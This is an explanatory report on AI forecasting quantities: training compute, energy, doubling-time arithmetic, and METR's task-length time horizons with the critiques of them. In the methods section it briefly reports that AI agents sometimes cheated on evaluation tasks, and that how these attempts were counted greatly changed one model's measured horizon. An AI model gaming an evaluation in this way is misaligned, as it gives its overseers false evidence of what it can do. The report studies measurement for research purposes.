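# Key numbers for AI forecasting: time horizons, computing power, cost, use and energy

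## What do these numbers measure, and what does a doubling time say?

AI forecasting means estimating how capable AI systems will become, and when. Most forecasters start from a few quantities they can plot over time: how long a task AI systems can complete, how much computation and money go into building them, how many specialised chips exist, how much people use the finished systems, and how much electricity all of this takes. Some of these figures are measured directly, while researchers estimate others from company accounts, press reports and known hardware properties. Forecasters usually describe the trends by growth factors and doubling times, and a small misunderstanding of either can move a forecast by years.

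### Training, inference and tokens

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer runs examples through the network, scores the output, and slightly adjusts every parameter so that the next output scores better. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference with every request, so a figure for one can't be used to estimate the other.

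Language models read and write text in units called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The ratio varies between languages, and two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Many tokens are never shown to a reader, because "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI bills those hidden steps as output. A company's token count can therefore rise quickly even if its customers read no more text.

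### Work and speed

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The number of FLOP measures how much work a computation takes. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips. The two are related in the same way as distance and speed. People often confuse them, partly because "FLOPS" can stand for either and partly because "compute" can mean both the work and the capacity to do it. The quantities are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

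Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, keeps a public database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems, and developers often leave out how much work went into training them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the institute fills such gaps, gives two main methods. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

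Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is typically between 30% and 50% in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The guide's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported that training it took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s. With 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

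The other method counts the operations directly. Epoch AI prefers it where the details are available, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. A standard network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, or two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six FLOP per parameter per token. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

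Sources count operations differently. Many chips do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, which Epoch AI counts as two operations, so a source that counts it as one will report half as many. Epoch AI also doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although chips do 16-bit operations faster. Older work sometimes uses the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine does in a day at 10^15 per second, or about 10^20. AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, compares it to the kilowatt-hour. The usual unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, which converts a mixed stock of chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed and ignores differences in memory and networking.

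### Power and energy

Electricity has the same pair of quantities. Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a device uses electricity at a given moment, and energy, measured in watt-hours, is the total it uses over a period. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. A year has 8,760 hours, so drawing one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

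Few installations run at full capacity all the time. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* gives the example of a one-megawatt generator that runs at half capacity for an hour and produces half a megawatt-hour. The same arithmetic applies to a building that consumes power. A hypothetical one-gigawatt data centre that draws 70% of its capacity on average uses 6.1 TWh a year. Anyone who multiplies its full capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year will get 8.76 TWh and overstate its consumption by more than 40%.

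### From a yearly factor to a doubling time

Suppose a quantity starts at x and grows by a factor g every year. After t years it stands at x × g^t, and it has doubled when g^t = 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives t × ln g = ln 2, so that t = ln 2 / ln g. In months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

The top of the fraction is about 8.32. To go the other way, g = 2^(12 / doubling time in months).

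| Growth factor per year | Percentage growth per year | Doubling time in months | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 20.5 | 0.18 | 7.6× |
| 2.5 | 150% | 9.1 | 0.40 | 98× |
| 3.5 | 250% | 6.6 | 0.54 | 525× |
| 5 | 400% | 5.2 | 0.70 | 3,125× |
| 10 | 900% | 3.6 | 1.00 | 100,000× |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of the main series, lets the reader switch between three ways of describing the same growth: growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The same change can seem larger in one unit than in another. Going from 5× to 10× a year doubles the growth factor but shortens the doubling time only from 5.2 months to 3.6. The "rule of 70" from personal finance, which estimates the doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage growth, is inaccurate at these speeds. For growth of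 150% a year it gives 5.6 months, but the correct figure is 9.1.

A doubling time makes sense only for a quantity with a true zero, such as FLOP, dollars or hours. An index score has an arbitrary zero, like a temperature in Celsius, so forecasters have to report its growth in points per year.

### Fitting the line

Real data never grow by exactly the same factor each year, so analysts fit a trend to the logarithms of the values. If x grows by a constant factor, then log x = a + b × t, where t is time in years. This is a straight line that rises by b each year, and the yearly growth factor is 10^b if the logarithms are to base ten. The usual method, least squares, finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. On a logarithmic scale those gaps correspond to ratios, so a value at twice the trend counts as much as a value at half of it.

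For example, the invented yearly values 10, 30, 80 and 270 have base-ten logarithms of 1.00, 1.48, 1.90 and 2.43. The best-fitting straight line through these logarithms rises by 0.47 a year. That is a trend of 10^0.47, or about 3× a year, with a doubling time of between seven and eight months, although growth in the individual years was 3×, 2.7× and 3.4×.

Careful analysts publish an interval with the slope, such as "5× a year, 90% interval 4× to 6×". The 90% means that if we could collect new data many times with the same kind of scatter, 90% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true slope. The interval narrows with more data points, a longer time span and less scatter. It covers only uncertainty in the slope, so an individual model can fall far from the line even when the slope is known precisely.

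The published interval around a doubling time often leaves out the larger part of the uncertainty. The standard calculation treats every point as an independent draw, but a few companies build most leading AI models on much the same chips, so the interval is too narrow. It also misses errors that affect all points alike, such as a wrong assumption about utilisation, because they shift the line without adding scatter. Nor does it account for the choice of points. One remedy for that is to repeat the fit on different selections, as Epoch AI did for training compute with all notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models of leading companies. The slopes agreed closely, which is more reassuring than a narrow interval around any one of them.

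Above all, the interval depends on the line being straight and staying straight. A bend near the end of a series shows up in only a few points, so a statistical test usually can't distinguish it from noise. For example, Epoch AI reports some evidence of a recent slowdown in chip sales, but it is not statistically significant and might be only a lull between two generations of chips. The lack of significance does not rule out a slowdown, because the data cannot yet settle the question.

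### Where the arithmetic misleads

A doubling time depends on the start date of the data, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a quantity measures 1, 5, 25, 50, 100 and 200 in six successive years. A trend line fitted to all six points gives growth of 2.8× a year and a doubling time of eight months. Without the first two points, growth is exactly 2× a year and the doubling time is twelve months. Both calculations are correct, but over the next five years the first trend multiplies the quantity by about 175 and the second by 32. If growth really did slow in the third year, the shorter window is the better guide to the present. But it has fewer points, and someone who chooses the window after looking at the chart can choose the one that gives the result they want, so the reason for a start date should not depend on the slope it produces.

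Another confusion is between flows and stocks. A flow is an amount per period, such as the chips sold this quarter. A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the chips installed today. Suppose that 1,000 chips are already in place, that yearly sales double for a while and then level off, and that no chip ever breaks:

| Year | Chips sold | Growth in sales | Chips installed at year's end | Growth in installed chips |
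|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 1,100 | 1.10× |
| 2 | 200 | 2× | 1,300 | 1.18× |
| 3 | 400 | 2× | 1,700 | 1.31× |
| 4 | 800 | 2× | 2,500 | 1.47× |
| 5 | 800 | 1× | 3,300 | 1.32× |

In this example, sales double each year from the second to the fourth, but the installed base always grows by less than half. In the fifth year sales stop growing, and the installed base still grows by a third. The two rates would converge only if sales kept doubling for many years. The term "compute growth" is used for both kinds of figure. Epoch AI tracks the computing power of chips sold each quarter, which is a flow, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* adds up the sales into a cumulative total. That total approximates the stock of installed computing power, but will exceed it as old chips fail or are retired.

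Errors in the rate also compound. A quantity that doubles every four months doubles six times in two years, growing 64×. One that doubles every seven months doubles about 3.4 times, growing roughly 11×. After four years, the first has grown 4,096× and the second about 116×. A three-month difference in doubling time therefore leads to about a sixfold difference in growth after two years and a 35-fold difference after four.

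Errors affect forecasts of dates less than forecasts of levels. Growth of about a thousandfold takes ten doublings, or 40 months at the faster pace and 70 at the slower. That gap is wide, but it still allows planning. An error in today's level matters even less, because it moves every future date by the same amount. If a quantity doubles every six months, a threefold error in its present value shifts every date by about nine and a half months, however far ahead it is.

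### Four grades of evidence

A number's source matters as much as the calculations based on it. The most reliable figures come from someone other than the developer who runs the test or reads the meter and publishes the method. The 50% time horizon is one such figure when an independent evaluator produces it. It is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, at which an AI system has a predicted 50% chance of success. Other groups can repeat this kind of measurement, though the result may still be a poor guide to what people care about.

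Figures disclosed by the company come next. The company usually knows the true value, and some disclosures, such as audited revenue, carry legal penalties if they are false. A user count in a blog post is weaker evidence. The company chooses which figure to publish, when to publish it and how to define it, and it can stop publishing when the numbers become unflattering.

Much of the data forecasters use is inferred from partial information. Epoch AI estimates chip counts from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press stories. It labels its training compute estimates for individual models by their 90% intervals: "confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training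 run. Some estimates of training compute are inferred from the model's test scores. Epoch AI warns against using those to study how compute affects scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

Projected figures, which are for future dates, are the weakest grade. A projection has every flaw of the data series it extends, and it also assumes that the trend will hold. Its error band may cover less uncertainty than readers expect. When Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute, its 80% intervals allowed for uncertainty about chip prices, the length of training runs and the spread of compute across models, but not for the differences between its "conservative" and "aggressive" scenarios.

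Many published numbers combine inputs of different grades, and the result takes the grade of its weakest important input. A power estimate that multiplies a measured wattage by a disclosed number of chips and a guessed utilisation is an inference, even if it is given to several decimal places.

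## How long a task can an AI system complete?

The best-known independent measurement of AI capability comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems can act on their own. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) proposed grading AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, which is hard to interpret in real-world terms. A length in hours is easier to picture, and forecasters can estimate how long it takes to double.

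In a blog post accompanying its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR suggested that this is because AI agents often have the knowledge and skill for each step but have trouble stringing many steps together.

### From a set of tasks to a number

The task suite that METR introduced in January 2026 contains 228 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. Most are problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they take a human from about a second to more than 20 hours. Of the 228 tasks, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, five are long machine-learning problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, and METR wrote the other 66 to cover very short tasks. Every task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

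A task has to be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily split up. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, which METR would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical task of several hours might be debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem.

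METR then finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the average on a logarithmic scale. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate.

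METR then tests AI agents, each made up of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. After trying out scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks, METR runs the agent several times on every task in the suite. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight attempts per task, while METR's page now gives six. Each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers then look for attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) found in June that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. The whole process usually takes at least a week or two.

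The last step turns the passes and failures into a curve. In a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave the formula, which can be rewritten as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On a logarithmic time axis, this is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts four times as much as a single task rather than 16 times.

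The formula assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. This is only roughly true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than two-minute tasks.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

p horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

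GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how to read the result. On the task suite in use at the time, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed on the forum LessWrong. The ratio between the two is about 5.5, which requires a β of about 0.81. Putting h = 137 minutes and that β into the formula gives a prediction for any length:

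| Human time for the task | Predicted chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 20 hours | 15% |

Success rates decline gradually as tasks get longer. By this curve, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours, would still complete about a quarter of the eight-hour tasks.

The predicted 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. METR found that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around GPT-5's time horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 fails a particular two-hour task, the user therefore can't assume that it will succeed on a second or third attempt.

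METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon by bootstrapping. It resamples its task suite at random, picking task families first, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. Repeating this many times gives a spread of horizons, from which METR takes its interval. The interval mainly reflects the choice of tasks. For recent models it often reaches a factor of two in both directions, because a different but equally sensible set of tasks could have given quite a different horizon.

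### What the number does not measure

An AI system's "time horizon" describes the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work before it fails. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, because they take fewer actions, often write a program in one go, and need to look up less. A model with an eight-hour horizon might therefore need much less than eight hours for a task that takes a person eight hours.

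A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of someone's job. METR times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task in the suite is closer to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer than for an employee who already knows the project and might need far less time. Most jobs also involve other people, and often no program could grade their results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

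The suite also covers only a few kinds of work. In a follow-up study, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons were of different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A statement such as "AI can now do 12-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of task and the 50% success rate.

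### The series from 2019 to early 2026

The first version of the series ran from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with a horizon of about two seconds, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which had a horizon of 56 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months. As a rough check, going from two seconds to 56 minutes takes between ten and eleven doublings, which over six years means a doubling time of a little under seven months.

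The researchers also compared the exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either. METR doesn't fit an S-curve, which levels off, to the data because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of an S-curve also looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

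In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228, according to its announcement, *Time Horizon 1.1*. More importantly, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The move had little effect on the results. When METR ran three models on the new tasks under both the old software and Inspect, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 116 minutes on one and 119 on the other, and the results for each of the other two models differed by only a minute.

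Changing the tasks did alter the trend:

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. METR didn't rerun the models from before 2023, so both trends use the same old readings for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. (METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half.)

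The second row is a fairer comparison. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the measured growth faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so that part of the faster growth is due to the change in tasks rather than the models.

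But both suites give shorter doubling times for later start dates, which the switch can't explain. Growth does seem to have sped up around 2023 or 2024, but it is harder to say by how much. METR re-estimated only 14 models with the new suite, and it published no interval for the trend since 2024, which covers only about two years. The 89-day doubling time implies yearly growth almost five times as large as the trend since 2019 does.

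The readings for individual models follow the same path, and their intervals widen as the horizons grow:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
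| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows are METR's figures from January 2026. The last is from March, after METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models. METR estimated the inflation at up to 20% of the published values, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

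Some sources still quote older figures. In January 2026, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with one of the paper's co-authors, still gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, its value on the old suite. GPT-5's horizon appears as both 2 hours 17 minutes and 3 hours 34 minutes. A horizon should be quoted with the suite version, or a reader may mistake a change of tasks for progress.

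The interval for Opus 4.6 came from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote there that she doesn't take the specific number literally. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of the crossing, including long ones that the model usually fails. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none over 30 hours. METR had timed humans on just five of the 31 and estimated the times for the others. With so few long tasks, a couple of chance successes or failures can move the crossing by many hours. This affects the upper end of the interval most, because almost nothing in the data rules out a very long horizon.

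When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. A measurement above 16 hours is good evidence that a model can do more than its predecessors, but it doesn't reliably show how much more, so two such measurements can't show that the time horizon has doubled. The series also has gaps because METR doesn't test every release, and at that point it had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

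### The update of November 2026

METR needed harder tasks, and on 20 November 2026 it published results with them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. It also added more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement, on which the models did less well.

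The length of task that leading models can complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026) cites The Information for both figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, on the technology site Paktechstan. If a working week means five eight-hour days, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is around 40 hours, more than three times the March figure for Opus 4.6 and well beyond the longest task in the earlier suite.

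A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. This suggests that the faster growth of recent years has continued, without clear evidence that it has sped up again. METR had found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days that includes the new figure. The new figure is also longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. It can look like a small acceleration because coverage of the update often gave the earlier rate as four months, which roughly matches the 131-day estimate, not the seven months in the original paper. Because the tasks have changed again, even a real difference of 20 days would be hard to attribute to the models.

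The levels are also fairly consistent. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes about 1.7 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate. Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, so the first 40-hour model would have been due around August, a few months before the update. This is a weak check, because the interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to include 40 hours.

METR's new suite has tasks long enough to distinguish the strongest models from each other, but it relies more heavily on estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Most of the human times are estimated because paying several experts to spend a week or more on each of dozens of tasks would be slow and expensive. The reported horizon of a working week is therefore only as reliable as those estimates.

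The growth rate of time horizons should be more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR's estimates of human time were all double the true values, the doubling time would stay the same. It would change if the estimates were worse for long tasks than for short ones, because the newest models' horizons depend most on the long tasks. Kinniment and colleagues published robustness checks and diagnostics with their results. Later that month, an outside re-analysis of METR's data by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons changed much more.

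### Why the 80% horizon is several times shorter

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one instead of one to one, so by the formula, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times as long as the 80% horizon. That ratio is only 2 when β is 2 (a steep curve), but it is 4 when β is 1 and about 10 when β is 0.6.

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. On METR's old task suite, o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6, and GPT-5's ratio was 5.5. The main reason for the gap is that a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. If only length mattered, a model would complete every task up to some length and none beyond it, and the two horizons would be the same. But a model fails some half-hour tasks because they need a skill it lacks, and completes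 some ten-hour tasks because they suit it. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks short enough that few of them need a skill it lacks.

The curve-fitting method also accounts for part of the gap. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even trivial ones. Those failures would be nearly impossible under a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallower. This lowers the 80% point and raises the 50% point.

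METR demonstrated this with Opus 4.6. It changed the data so that the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which is better than its real record. The 50% horizon still fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve could be steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. METR then fitted other reasonable curves, including some that allow for occasional failure on easy tasks. For recent models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The published figures therefore probably exaggerate the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, though it remains large under all of these methods.

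This method can't reliably measure time horizons at higher success rates. The formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but that number would depend almost entirely on rare failures at trivial tasks, and on whether METR had made a mistake in one of those tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, with reliable data on how long they take humans.

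METR describes the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons as very similar. Under the formula, they grow at the same rate if β stays the same from one generation of models to the next. A test by METR gives some support for treating β as constant. When METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it, the curves with a single β for all models predicted best. The differences in β between models may therefore be mostly noise.

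The evidence favours equal growth in the 50% and 80% horizons over the long run, but it is unclear whether the 80% horizon has recently fallen behind. The published 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon, while GPT-5's was nearly a fifth of its own. This difference would suggest that the 80% horizon is growing more slowly, but the two measurements come from different task suites, and Opus 4.6's 50% horizon depends more on the choice of curve than any other model's.

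If the 50% and 80% time horizons grow at the same rate, the 80% horizon lags by a fixed delay. A ratio of 5.5 between them is about two and a half doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach a given task length at 80% reliability roughly nine months after they reach it at 50%. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, the delay would be about 17 months.

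## How far can the time-horizon trend be trusted?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI systems. The writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it is impossible to draw meaningful conclusions from it. Some of the problems critics have raised make a particular model's horizon uncertain but don't affect the growth rate. Others would change the growth rate, or mean that the trend holds only for a narrow kind of work.

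### Are the human times right?

METR expresses every horizon in human time, so any error in the human times carries over into the horizons. METR has only about four human attempts at a typical task. Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian re-analysed METR's public data in October 2026 and report that 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have no usable measurement of human time, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. The longest tasks are the least likely to have measured times, with only five of 31 having them.

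Cost is a large part of the problem. Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost at least $720,000, and few experienced programmers could leave their jobs for the month that one attempt would take.

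Witkin objects to who the testers were and how METR paid them. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. Its original paper used 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and some people attempted several tasks. METR paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. It also offered bonuses, but the speed bonus went only to the fastest person on each task, so Witkin thinks the average tester still had more to gain by taking longer.

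His best evidence is about how much unfamiliarity with a task slows people down. METR once gave problems from its own codebase to outside testers and to the engineers who maintain that code, and the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that testers spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

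The published horizons are therefore much too long for judging whether an AI system could replace an experienced employee. But comparing the system with newcomers is arguably fairer, because it is also new to the task.

If all the human times were off by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. METR's paper argued that even with a tenfold error, the trend would lead in under a decade to AI agents that can do many software tasks that take humans days or weeks. Witkin replies that the factor probably varies with task length. An expert can't save much time on a one-minute task but may save most of the time on a ten-hour one, so using expert times would shorten the long tasks most and make the measured growth slower.

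METR's time horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 206-fold increase, or 7.7 doublings in 35 months, about one every four and a half months. If experts are no faster than METR's testers on the short tasks but ten times as fast on the long ones, the increase measured in expert time would be roughly 21-fold, or 4.4 doublings, one every eight months. At that rate, horizons would still grow 2.8-fold a year.

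ErnestScribbler's re-analysis in November 2026 tested the human times more directly. It allowed for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task and the guesswork in METR's estimates. These adjustments changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

The horizons themselves were less stable, although their intervals widened by only 14%, presumably because random errors in many different tasks largely cancel out. But an error shared by all the tasks would remain. If METR's testers as a group differed from typical experts by as much as one tester usually differs from another, every horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Taking account of failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because leaving them out makes tasks look quicker than they are. Someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task would have taken them longer than that.

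ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that could change the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, its times for long tasks are too short, and horizons are growing faster than METR reports. This would work against the bias that Witkin describes. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. Until someone checks, the sign of the net error is unknown.

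### Does the formula produce the trend?

*How to game the METR plot*, a post that circulated among forecasters online, makes the more radical objection that the straight line on METR's chart is close to a tautology. It argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, any new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the trend. METR also adds mostly models that it expects to push the frontier, and developers are working hard to improve on this type of task.

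The objection fails for the trend as a whole because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR's formula never uses release dates. The formula converts a model's test results into a horizon, but it doesn't determine how soon a better model appears. If progress had stopped in 2024, the formula would have produced a flat line from then on.

The objection is more justified for the most recent estimates, which depend on very few long tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the time horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. The 14.5-hour estimate predates METR's correction to its curve-fitting.

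Nguyen and Fithian found a subtler problem in METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. The formula from the previous section can be rewritten as:

log-odds of success = ability − slope × log₂(human time)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so they are zero when the chance of success is 50%. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(human time) with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They fitted one spline for all 26 models, requiring only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

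Equal distances on METR's chart don't always represent equal gains in ability. A small improvement is enough to raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the spline was an improvement or just a closer fit to noise. They divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. Both versions of their method predicted better on average than a METR-style straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these models the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's published 95% interval.

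The flat stretch mostly affects how to interpret progress in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes was inside it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, about an hour in February 2025, was beyond it, so part of the increase between them was easier to achieve. Horizons have since kept doubling at least as fast, on tasks where each doubling is harder, so these data show little sign of a slowdown in underlying ability.

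Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these values were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore show general ability at software tasks better than it shows task length, which its vertical axis is supposed to measure. The two researchers do not dispute the exponential growth.

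Their finding is more worrying for the future of the series. The tasks they studied run up to about 30 hours, and there is no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line for longer ones. A modest improvement could look like a huge leap if difficulty is flat again between, say, 40 and 400 hours, and real progress could look like a stall if difficulty rises unusually steeply there. The tasks that METR added in November 2026 are in this unstudied range.

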